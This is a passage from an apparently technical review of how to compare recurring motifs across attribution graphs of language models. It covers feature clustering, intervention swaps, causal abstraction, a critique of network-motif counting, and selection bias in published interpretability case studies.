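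In a Dallas graph from Gemma-2-2B, the procedure placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A public human annotation of the same prompt used 21 features in five supernodes. A researcher can trace every assignment the procedure makes to a threshold, but Birardi and Paulo did not test how sensitive the groupings are to those thresholds. They also report that the four roles simplify a finer structure in the data. Two features with the same role can therefore have quite different functions.

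Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compare behaviour in a different way, using MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. For each neuron they compute an attribution profile with two parts. The input part measures how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activity, and the output part measures how much the neuron raises or lowers each likely next token. Two neurons are similar if both parts match. For one prompt, the score is

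S = 2 × I × O / (I + O)

Here I is the similarity of the input parts and O the similarity of the output parts, with negative values set to zero. If both are zero, so is S. The method averages the score over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into clusters.

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6 get a score of 0.72. If their output similarity is −0.8 instead, the score is zero, however alike their inputs are. This separates neurons that promote "Austin" from neurons that respond to the same words but suppress it. On questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every likely output, compared with 10% to 14% for a standard clustering method.

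In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, setting one of the clusters, labelled "Dallas Texas", to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But the label suggests that the cluster combines the city with the state, which are separate steps in the hand-made graphs. This may be because a profile includes only the prompt's tokens and the final outputs. A Texas neuron activated through Dallas traces back to the same word as a Dallas neuron, and both promote the same answer, so grouping neurons by profile can merge two steps of a chain into one.

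The method also gives a score of zero to any two neurons that never appear in the same circuit. That is reasonable for finding parts that work together, but it means the method can't identify Texas and California neurons as counterparts if each appears only on prompts about its own state.

Profiles work better for variations on a single prompt. Arora and colleagues clustered neurons across about 150 rewordings of a prompt that sometimes led the model to give harmful medical advice. One cluster responded to the word "pills". Setting this cluster to zero on the original prompt raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, so the cluster had apparently helped to prevent such advice.

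### Same roles, different features

The Dallas and Oakland graphs match under the third criterion because their nodes pair off one to one so that every edge in one graph has a counterpart with the same sign in the other. Each of the three shared supernodes pairs with itself. Researchers can measure a partial match by the proportion of edges that the best pairing preserves.

The pairing also works for prompts about different subjects. One set of prompts that Birardi and Paulo tested asks for the founder of the company that makes a product. A hypothetical graph for the iPhone prompt could have supernodes for "iPhone", "company", "Apple", "founder", "say a founder" and "say Jobs". None of these appears in the Dallas graph, so the overlap is zero, but the five edges can be the same.

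Whether the roles match depends on how generally they are described. The iPhone graph fits "subject, bridge entity, answer" but not "city, state, capital." A researcher who chooses the description after seeing both graphs can almost always find one that fits both.

Two graphs can also overlap perfectly but represent different computations. For example, a prompt might ask for a city, other than the capital, in the state containing Dallas. Its graph could have the same six supernodes and five edges as the original, except that "say a capital" now inhibits "say Austin". If Texas contributes 2.0 and "say a capital" contributes −1.5, "say Austin" still receives 0.5 and can remain in the graph. A comparison that ignores signs would treat the two graphs as identical.

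| Compared with the Dallas graph | Shared supernodes | Shared edges, ignoring sign | Shared edges, counting sign | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 | Match |
| Founder of the company that makes the iPhone | 0/12 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 | 0/10 = 0 | Match if described generally |
| City that is not the capital | 6/6 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | One is reversed |

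The global weight between two features keeps the same sign on every prompt, but the weight between two supernodes can change sign, because two boxes labelled "say a capital" can contain different features with opposite effects. Patel and colleagues guard against part of this problem by telling their language model never to merge "suppress X" with "X", and to keep features that promote a word separate from those that represent it.

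#### When labels are too broad

Feature splitting can make similar computations look different, and broad labels can have the opposite effect. Suppose an annotator labels the Dallas and Texas features "place" and the Austin features "say a place", so the graph becomes "place → place → say a place". A prompt such as "Lyon is in France. Paris is in" could produce the same sequence, although the model might be copying "France" from the first sentence instead of recalling a fact.

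Patel and colleagues ask their language model to choose how broad each label should be based on the prompt. In the Dallas graph, other Southern states might share one supernode while Texas has its own. This helps explain a single answer, but it makes labels hard to compare across graphs, because a feature for Louisiana could belong to "Southern states" in one graph and "Louisiana" in another.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, deal with this by fixing the labels before comparing graphs. They studied 20 responses from three small models to people disclosing suicidal thoughts. For each response, they traced up to ten distinctive words and merged the resulting graphs. Merging was straightforward because the graphs for a response all came from the same text, so a feature at a given position was the same node in each graph.

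To compare different responses, the team pooled the 100 most important features from each one. For each of the three models, a language model then proposed a list of concepts and assigned every feature to one of them or to "other". The table shows how often concepts and the connections between them recurred.

| Model that wrote the responses | Responses | Concepts in at least two | Concepts in all | Connections in at least two |
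|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 20 of 20 | 11 | 136 of 1,008 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 19 of 21 | 0 | 221 of 911 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 | 20 of 20 | 10 | 485 of 1,301 (37%) |

Nearly all the concepts recurred, but most connections did not. The instructions favoured concepts that appeared in several responses, which makes their recurrence weaker evidence. As a check that didn't depend on labels, the team counted the exact features that appeared in at least two responses, and found 109, 91 and 123 for the three models. These counts don't show whether the recurring features were connected in the same way.

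Goel and colleagues say their graphs are descriptive and do not show causal mechanisms. The Qwen results are especially indirect, because the team traced those responses through a different Qwen model. The method also adds up positive and negative connections across responses, so a concept that promotes another in one response and suppresses it in the next may seem to have little effect.

### Same graph, different logic

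Even two graphs with identical nodes, edges and signs can behave differently. Suppose "Texas" and "say a capital" each contribute 1.5 to "say Austin". If the threshold of "say Austin" is 2.0, it needs both inputs, but if the threshold is 1.0, either is enough. The graph is the same in both cases because it shows only the contributions. Removing one input turns "say Austin" off in the first case but leaves it on in the second.

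*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies such connections as AND, OR and ADDER gates. In a circuit for the name-completion task, the OR gates received edges almost only from components with the same function, which suggests that those edges were interchangeable. Two graphs could therefore have different edges into an OR gate and still do the same thing, and measuring edge overlap would not show that similarity.

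One way to compare responses to interventions is a transplant, which takes features from one prompt and inserts them into another, as when California replaces Texas in the Dallas prompt. If it works, the later steps can use either representation. The other way is a parallel test, which makes the corresponding change separately in each domain. The iPhone example needs a parallel test because Apple has no capital, so inserting it in place of Texas would make no sense. The test would replace Apple with another company and check whether the model names that company's founder. Success would show that both domains use an intermediate step, but not that they use the same parts of the model.

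Birardi and Paulo ran such tests in four domains. For each pair of prompts, they suppressed the features of the original subject and amplified those of the new one. They counted a test as a success when the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer. For comparison, they changed randomly chosen features, matching the number changed in each layer.

| Domain | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
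|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features clearly matter, but the success rates don't measure how often two prompts share an intermediate step. The researchers tried changing the features for the subject, the intermediate fact and the answer in every combination, and counted the best result for each pair. Some successes may therefore have come from inserting the answer directly. A stricter count would include only swaps of the intermediate fact.

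The random sets also show why redirecting an answer is better evidence than removing it. In three of the four domains, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did, but rarely produced the new answer. Checking only whether the original answer disappeared would have made the random features look more important.

Failed swaps can also mislead, because a swap can fail when the new answer is hard to produce, even if the same kind of lookup leads to it. Swaps to the capitals of a few states, including Nevada and Vermont, almost never worked. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the model seldom predicts these capitals even without an intervention.

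### The same abstract algorithm

The loosest criterion comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must produce the result the algorithm predicts. For the capital questions, the algorithm could be "find the state, then find its capital". Changing the part that corresponds to the state so that it represents California should change the answer to Sacramento. By this criterion, two subgraphs count as the same motif if the same algorithm passes this test in both.

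Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. Then they check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Their score, congruity, is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the representations then don't distinguish the two models.

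Sun and Toneva tested congruity on networks with known algorithms, whose task was to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted the numbers. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the name-completion task, it averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in each family. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why.

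The method can also compare two tasks within one model. In GPT-2, predicting ordinary next tokens had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. A researcher would therefore need a score above 0.48 to argue that a particular kind of prediction resembles identifying parts of speech. Sun and Toneva found such scores for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation.

A description of an algorithm can be too abstract to be useful. For example, "retrieve a fact connected with Dallas" describes both the two-step lookup and the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Sun and Toneva therefore define interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They also cite work showing that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can implement one algorithm. So two subgraphs that implement the same algorithm may not share any parts.

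### Which criterion does each claim need?

No single criterion suits every claim about motifs. The standard below matches each kind of claim to the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Criterion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same features take part on both prompts | Same features | Overlap well above that of unrelated prompts, with the same transcoder and pruning |
| The model uses the same concept on both prompts | Same behaviour | Similar responses and effects on prompts that were not used to group the features |
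| The two graphs have the same structure | Same roles in the same order | Matching edges and signs, with roles defined before the comparison |
| The model computes both answers in the same way | Same roles and same response to interventions | Changes to the intermediate step redirect both answers, and matched random changes do not |
| The model reuses one mechanism | Same features or behaviour, and same response to interventions | Changing the shared part affects both prompts in the predicted way |
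| Two models use the same algorithm | Same algorithm | A stated level of abstraction and interventions in both models |

The Dallas and Oakland graphs meet every requirement for shared structure except defining roles in advance. The California transplant also suggests that the second lookup uses at least partly the same mechanism for both states. To show that the model computes both answers in the same way, a researcher would also need to run the reverse swap, inserting Texas into the Oakland prompt, and compare both swaps with random changes. Even successful swaps with the prompt about the founder of the company that makes the iPhone would support only the claim that the model uses the same kind of computation. To show that it reuses the Dallas mechanism, a researcher would have to find a part whose disruption impairs both lookups without making the model worse at everything.

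## Can motifs be found by counting small wiring patterns?

A program can count wiring patterns in any number of graphs, because counting them doesn't require the labels, extra prompts or new experiments needed to compare roles or responses to interventions. Biologists have done this for networks of genes and neurons since the early 2000s and call it network motif analysis.

### How the counting works

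The comparison with randomized networks comes from *Network Motifs* by Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002). Directed edges can connect three nodes in 13 ways, including ways with two-way links. A program counts each pattern in the real network, then shuffles the network and counts again. To shuffle, it repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their targets, so every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. After many shuffled versions, typically 1,000, each pattern gets a score:

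Z = (observed count − mean shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The best-known motif is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. The table gives the team's counts for four networks.

| Network | Feedforward loops | Shuffled versions | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes of the bacterium *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Genes of baker's yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
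| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic logic chip | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

Food webs, in contrast, had fewer feedforward loops than their shuffled versions. Because food webs carry energy rather than information, Milo and colleagues suggested that the loop helps networks process information. They also warned that their method would miss any pattern that matters to a network's function but isn't unusually frequent.

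### Feedforward loops in 99 attribution graphs

In February 2026, Michael J. Kenney applied the method to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. Neuronpedia's graphs do not come from a random sample of prompts. The site lists his program, Circuit-Motifs, among its community projects (Neuronpedia, 2026). His study is the unreviewed post that LessWrong automatically rejected as reliant on a language model, and no reviewed study seems to have repeated the count.

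Kenney compared each graph with 1,000 shuffled versions. He says the shuffling preserved each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and kept all edges pointing from earlier to later layers. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in all 99 graphs (mean Z-score 25.7), as were simple chains in 97% of the graphs (mean Z-score 19.8). Patterns with two-way links were much rarer than expected, most with mean Z-scores between −15 and −17.

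Kenney then compared nine categories of prompt, including arithmetic, code and safety. Larger graphs get larger scores, so he rescaled each graph's list of scores to the same overall length, which leaves only the proportions between patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the categories had similarities of 0.90 to 0.998. He counted 16 patterns, including three in which at least one node is unconnected, and 11 of the 16 differed in strength between categories. He concludes that all the tasks share one structural backbone.

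### The baseline can't be as described

Influence runs only forwards through the model, so an attribution graph has no cycles and therefore no two-way links. If the shuffled graphs had kept the order of the layers, they couldn't have contained any either. The observed count, the mean and the standard deviation would all be zero, and Z would be undefined. A score of −15 requires shuffled graphs with many two-way links, so either the shuffling lost that order or the program made some other mistake.

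Milo and colleagues had avoided this problem in their three-node analysis. They explain in their *Supplementary Web material* that the shuffling preserved each node's number of two-way links, so the program compared a network without two-way links only with shuffled networks that also had none.

The positive score for chains also suggests a problem. Suppose a graph has the edges A→B, B→C, A→C and D→E. Swapping the targets of the last two gives A→E and D→C. Every node keeps its number of edges and all edges still run forwards, but the triangle formed by A, B and C becomes a chain.

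| | Feedforward loops | Open chains | Fan-outs | Fan-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an open chain, A feeds B and B feeds C, with no edge between A and C. In a fan-out, one node feeds two unconnected nodes, and in a fan-in, two unconnected nodes feed one. These three patterns and the feedforward loop are the only ways to connect three nodes in a graph without cycles.

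The exact trade in the example holds in general. A node's edge counts determine how many ways its incoming edges can be paired with its outgoing edges, and each pair belongs either to an open chain or to a feedforward loop. A similar argument covers the other two patterns. With the baseline Kenney describes, a graph with more feedforward loops than expected must therefore have fewer open chains than expected, by the same number. If the loops score 25.7, the chains must score −25.7. Both scores can be positive only if the shuffled graphs contain cycles or two-way links, or if they don't preserve the edge counts.

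*Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops* reports that feedforward loops were enriched in all the gene networks it analysed, while chains, fan-ins and fan-outs were depleted, as expected.

This also undermines the comparison between tasks. Under the baseline as described, the four possible connected patterns would always score z, −z, −z and −z. After rescaling, every graph with an excess of feedforward loops would have the same profile, whatever the model was doing. Under the baseline Kenney seems to have used, much of the similarity comes from patterns with two-way links, which no attribution graph can contain. A pattern's weight in the comparison is roughly the square of its score. With the reported averages, five of these two-way patterns have a combined weight of about 1,280, compared with 1,050 for feedforward loops and chains combined.

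### How much order alone can explain

There are eight ways to direct the three edges of a triangle. Six form a feedforward loop, and the other two form a cycle. *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* uses the same division for gene networks without two-way links. If cycles are impossible, every triangle is a feedforward loop.

A baseline that ignores order turns some of these triangles into cycles, so feedforward loops look unusually common in the real graph. One of Kenney's graphs, for the refusal of a harmful request, has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Placing that many edges at random between the nodes gives about 2,700 feedforward loops on average if every edge has to run forwards, but only about 1,100 if edges can run either way. Neither method is biased towards triangles. Preserving each node's edge counts would narrow the gap, since early nodes would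 still have mostly outgoing edges, but there is no reason to expect it to close the gap. Much of the reported Z of 19 for this graph could therefore be due to the order of the layers.

Attribution graphs may still have more feedforward loops than properly ordered random graphs. To find out, someone would have to rerun the analysis with shuffles that reject any backward edge. That would take little work, since Kenney's program is open source.

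### The same dispute in biology

Biologists argued about baselines soon after the method appeared. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that a pattern can be common because of how a network forms, even if it was not selected for its function. In the worm, for example, neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons, so those connected to the same neuron are likely to be near each other too, and shuffling the connections removes this clustering.

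To demonstrate the problem, they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with nearby pairs more likely to connect. This rule did not favour any pattern. The network still had significantly more feedforward loops than 2,000 shuffled versions of it, and significantly more of two four-node patterns that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm.

Their second example is closer to an attribution graph. They grew networks by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to connect to nodes that already had many connections. When every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, feedforward loops were always over-represented. When the directions were random, the loops were under-represented. Attribution graphs resemble the first case because their edges run from earlier features to later ones.

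Later work partly supports both sides. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2024) describes tests of the standard method on random networks with no real motifs. The method found almost no false motifs when its baseline matched the process that generated the network, but it found some when the baseline was wrong. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) also notes that ignoring hierarchy or groups can create spurious motifs, but that spatial constraints or group structure alone can't fully explain most measured three-node profiles. A better baseline might therefore weaken a result without eliminating it.

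For attribution graphs, a better baseline would have to preserve features' token positions as well as the order of layers, because both restrict which edges are possible. If features connect mostly within a position, or to a few important positions, the graph will be clustered in the same way as the worm's neurons.

### How the tools produce triangles

Nearly every pair of features has some connection through the residual stream. Before pruning, a path from A through B to C therefore nearly always forms a feedforward loop with a direct edge from A to C, though that edge may be weak.

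Pruning a graph for influence on one output favours triangles that end at that output. Two connected features that both feed the output directly form a feedforward loop with it. If 20 surviving features feed the output and 60 edges connect them to one another, 60 loops end at that one node. Shuffling an already pruned graph doesn't reproduce this selection. A fairer test would shuffle the full graph first and then prune it in the same way as the real one.

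Feature splitting multiplies the count further. Suppose the transcoder represents "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" with four features each, and all of them connect in the expected way. The one mechanism in the Dallas graph then produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 feedforward loops. *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* (2024) calls this kind of inflation a combinatorial artifact. In its example, one large star and one large clique (a group of nodes all connected to one another) produce 220 × 126 = 27,720 overlapping copies of one pattern, and the standard test then wrongly flags that pattern as significant.

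Kenney examined some of the loops in a Dallas graph. The strongest, with a weight of 46.3, runs from the word "state" to a feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2, so it mostly reflects the model detecting a word in the prompt. Another loop, with a weight of 6.8, runs from an "Austin/Texas" feature to "say Austin" features in layers 15 and 16. Kenney treats it as the step that resolves the question, but two of its three nodes have the same role. Neither loop is the one from Dallas through Texas that Lindsey and colleagues described.

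The results also varied with the type of transcoder. Kenney compared graphs of 21 prompts that others had traced in Claude Haiku with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The feedforward loop scored highest in all 21 per-layer graphs, but chains scored slightly higher than the feedforward loop in 13 of the 21 cross-layer graphs. The model and prompts were the same, so this difference comes from the transcoder.

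### Does the wiring determine what a loop does?

Even a sound count wouldn't show what the loops do. A loop is coherent only if it has an even number of negative edges, and Kenney's method ignores the signs of edges, so it can't establish that the loops are coherent. One of the loops he inspected in the Dallas graph has a single negative edge, on the direct route, so it is incoherent and its two routes partly cancel.

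In gene networks, a coherent feedforward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose A activates B, and C needs input from both. If B takes time to build up, a short pulse from A ends before B can act on C. Kenney suggests that loops in a language model might likewise require evidence to arrive by two routes, though he calls this an open question. The biological explanation doesn't carry over directly, because it depends on a delay. In an attribution graph, each feature has one fixed value at each token, so there is no short pulse to filter out.

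Even in biology, wiring often doesn't determine function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, simulated the bi-fan, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. Depending on whether the connections promoted or repressed, and how they combined, one output could require both inputs, respond to either of them or mainly follow one. They concluded that the pattern has no characteristic behaviour. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015) found similar variety in nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits, which covered 104 possible wirings. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred.

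*Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (2016) replies that these studies define function too narrowly. Wiring may not determine which genes are active, but it does affect more general properties, such as how many states a circuit can settle into. Circuits with and without feedback loops differ sharply in this respect. That distinction may be useful for genes, but it can't separate one attribution graph from another, because none of them contains feedback.

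### Predicting reasoning errors from a graph

Graph structure might still be useful without an interpretation of each loop, if it differs between good and bad reasoning. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had the model solve problems in written steps, built an attribution graph for each step, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was correct.

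The classifier uses three groups of measurements, none of which counts three-node patterns. The first describes the whole graph, including how many features remain after pruning and the model's confidence in its output. The second describes the activation and influence of individual features. The third describes connections, including the density of edges and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

The problems were artificial true-or-false expressions (Boolean), artificial arithmetic, and GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems. The table gives the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The last column shows the best result from methods that use only the model's output or its raw internal activity.

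| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

The graphs beat every other method when training and test problems came from the same source. The advantage was large on arithmetic, but catching 95% of the errors still meant wrongly flagging 37% of the correct steps.

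The signatures of error carried over poorly to other problems. A classifier trained on one of the two artificial sets retained some predictive power on the other. A classifier trained on Boolean expressions did slightly worse than guessing on word problems, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different domains have different signatures. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, which shows that one classifier can learn several signatures but doesn't show that the domains share one.

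The connections between features also mattered less than the features themselves. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of connections lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measurements of individual features lowered it to 88.3. The groups of measurements may overlap, so these drops don't show how well each group could predict alone.

In one arithmetic problem, the classifier flagged a step in which the model multiplied too early, and the team traced the mistake to a single feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add first and reach the right answer. They could correct the error because they knew what the feature represented, which they could not have learned from the shape of the graph alone.

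## How common are the motifs when nobody chooses the prompts?

Nearly all the motifs described so far come from prompts that researchers chose. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of prompts gave them satisfying insight, and they call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They say that even on these prompts, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

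The one-quarter figure measures the method's success more than the model's behavior. On the other three quarters of the prompts, the model may use the same motifs, different ones, or nothing that a graph can show. It's also unclear whether the figure applies to ordinary text, because the team chose the prompts it tried and didn't define "satisfying".

### From a prompt to a published motif

Selection begins with the prompts developers use to build their tools. Ameisen and colleagues list theirs, which include "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" and the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. The *circuit-tracer* tool comes with 15 annotated demonstration graphs for Gemma-2-2B, and five use prompts from that list with at most small changes. Arora and colleagues tested their automatic labelling on the question about Dallas, as did Patel and colleagues. Methods refined on a few familiar prompts will probably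 work best on similar ones.

Case studies tend to leave out prompts that depend mainly on attention. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how it found the right name. In another example, the model picks the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traces the letter "B" back to the correct option but doesn't show how the model determined that the option was correct. The team calls its graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases and mostly chose case studies that avoid the problem. Ordinary text often repeats names, so these case studies could miss a lot of what models do.

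The researcher also chooses which output token to explain. For the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs for "rabbit" and "like". A token picked at random from the same line could easily have been "was" or "a".

Pruning then removes most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues cut the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 27, which lowered its completeness (the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining features account for) from 0.87 to 0.58. Lindsey and colleagues tagged some nodes of interest in the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku so that pruning would keep them. Tagging makes a graph easier to explore, but a tagged node's presence in the final graph is not evidence of its importance.

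The published diagrams contain even less, because they also leave out the "boring" circuits. Ameisen and colleagues therefore chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their diagrams explain.

Researchers then choose which graphs to test with follow-up experiments. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run these experiments only after picking an interesting case. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the results, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, which makes a typical effect look larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

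Researchers leave most of the remaining failures out of their papers. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that researchers are less likely to report negative results and may pick unusually compelling examples of a model's output. Readers can rarely detect this selection from the published examples. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. Even when others can reproduce a stated procedure, they can't tell whether the original researchers followed it or tried alternatives they didn't report. The same problem applies to attribution graphs, because a researcher can trace twenty prompts and publish the graph for only one.

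### A search through 1,000 Wikipedia snippets

The closest thing to a survey of unselected prompts is the open-ended search by Patel and colleagues. Annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two hours, so 1,000 graphs could take up to 2,000 hours. Their automatic pipeline labels a heavily pruned graph for 3 to 6 cents, or about $30 to $60 for 1,000. The search had five steps:

1. The team collected Wikipedia sentences and cut them off after 8 to 15 words. Half of the 1,000 prompts also included the complete sentence before the unfinished one. The articles came from searches on topics such as World War II, jazz and neuroscience, and the team added random pages until it had enough candidates.
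2. They kept a prompt only if Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word was the true one, with a probability of at most 80%. The word also couldn't be a stop word (a very common word such as "the"), a punctuation mark or a short fragment. Only a few percent of the candidates passed.
3. They built, pruned and labelled a graph for each prompt as they had for the questions about capitals, with the language model GPT-5 mini writing the labels.
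4. A second language model, GPT-5.4, rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five kinds of interest.
5. The team used the ratings to select ten graphs, reviewed them by hand and found two interesting.

The first of the two began "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completed with "Fork". Many active features related to rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the team let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning.

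A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so river features could help predict "Fork" even if the model is not planning a later word. The team reports no intervention on this graph, so the graph meets only the first of the usual conditions for planning, an early representation.

The second graph is the one for *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, with its competing award categories. The team again reports no intervention to confirm it.

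### Why two out of ten isn't a prevalence

The prevalence of a motif is the share of graphs in a defined population that contain it. The team reviewed only graphs that the language model had rated as promising, so two out of ten, or 20%, measures how often the reviewers agreed with the model's rating and doesn't estimate prevalence.

The rate of two in 1,000, or 0.2%, is correct only if none of the other 990 graphs is interesting, and nobody reviewed those. If the team had also read 100 of them at random and found three interesting ones, it would estimate about 30 interesting graphs among the 990 and 32 in total. That would be 3.2%, sixteen times as high.

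Both fractions measure how many graphs were judged interesting as a whole, not how many contained a particular motif, and the two graphs were interesting for different reasons. To estimate how common planning is, reviewers would have to check every sampled graph for it, including the uninteresting ones.

The filters in the second step also limit what any count could show. Suppose 3% of candidates pass and 10% of those involve two-step lookup. The rate in the whole pool would be 0.3% if the rejected candidates never involve it, and 10% if they involve it equally often. These cases can't be told apart from the 1,000 graphs alone.

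Without the filters, a survey of running text would include many graphs for words such as "of". Ameisen and colleagues used a similar limit on confidence for the same reason. But a prompt can be easy for the model and still require an interesting mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, so with that model the 80% limit would exclude the best-known example of two-step lookup.

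### What the instructions favour and hide

Patel and colleagues published their instructions to both language models. The rating scale defines five kinds of interest:

- a hidden intermediate concept or multi-hop reasoning
- parallel or competing computation
- abstraction beyond the words of the prompt
- an unexpected mechanism
- any other interesting structure

The first four come with examples marked "Paper", most of which match findings by Lindsey and colleagues. They include Texas as the hidden step between Dallas and Austin, the two paths in addition, and the features shared between languages. A graph that resembles a known motif can therefore score high by matching these examples, while a new kind of motif has to score well as unexpected or as other structure. Both graphs that the team found interesting resemble patterns from the 2025 paper. Those patterns may be common, but the search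 would tend to return them even if they were rare.

The rating model's template contains the prompt, the prediction, the supernodes and descriptions of some influential features, but no separate entry for the edges. The model therefore has to judge whether the supernodes form a genuine chain mostly from their names. Given "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", it can easily infer the connections from geography alone.

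The labelling instructions have a stronger effect on what the search can find. They prohibit GPT-5 mini from creating groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances". A later step, headed "Grammar kill", breaks up any such groups that remain, with an exception for words that are central in meaning. The instructions for describing individual features also rule out linguistic terms such as "noun phrase".

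These rules make diagrams easier to read, but they leave the search almost unable to detect syntax. The model that rates the graphs could still detect grammar from the descriptions of individual features, but it is instructed that only the structure of the supernodes matters. The Wikipedia filter on output words also excludes many examples of grammar. Four of the 15 *circuit-tracer* demonstration graphs concern grammar, such as the choice of "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and the filter would reject all four because their outputs are "is", "are" or a full stop.

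The table applies the whole procedure to patterns that researchers have already reported.

| Pattern | What helps the search find it | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop lookup | A score of its own | The 80% limit on confidence |
| Parallel paths | A score of its own | Labels that don't separate the paths |
| Planning a later word | An example on the rating scale | No "a" or "an" among the outputs |
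| Default-and-inhibit | Little | No inactive features, wrong answers or chats with an assistant |
| Information on punctuation | Little | Grouping that ignores token positions |
| Clause boundaries | Little | Filters and labelling rules against grammar |
| Late suppressing features | A rule that keeps "suppress X" separate | No score of their own |
| "Boring" circuits | Little | Low scores for obvious mechanisms |

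The addition problems show that labels can be clear and accurate but useless for counting mechanisms. Only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Another 65% were named for surface tokens such as digits, and 29% for the output of a number. Yet in an automated interpretability test, a language model given a supernode's description picked the matching feature out of ten 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

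### Public collections of graphs

Since 2025, anyone has been able to make and share attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of a library for building them on open models. Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia generates graphs on demand and hosts those that users upload.

Even a random sample from this collection would contain only prompts that people thought worth tracing. New users are likely to start with famous examples and vary them, so the collection probably has far more questions about state capitals than ordinary text does. Repeated prompts also mean that the collection has fewer independent cases than graphs. If 40 of 100 graphs are variations on the Dallas prompt, a motif found in all 40 may count as only one independent case. The same concerns apply to the 99 Neuronpedia graphs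 in Kenney's count of wiring patterns, however good his statistics are.

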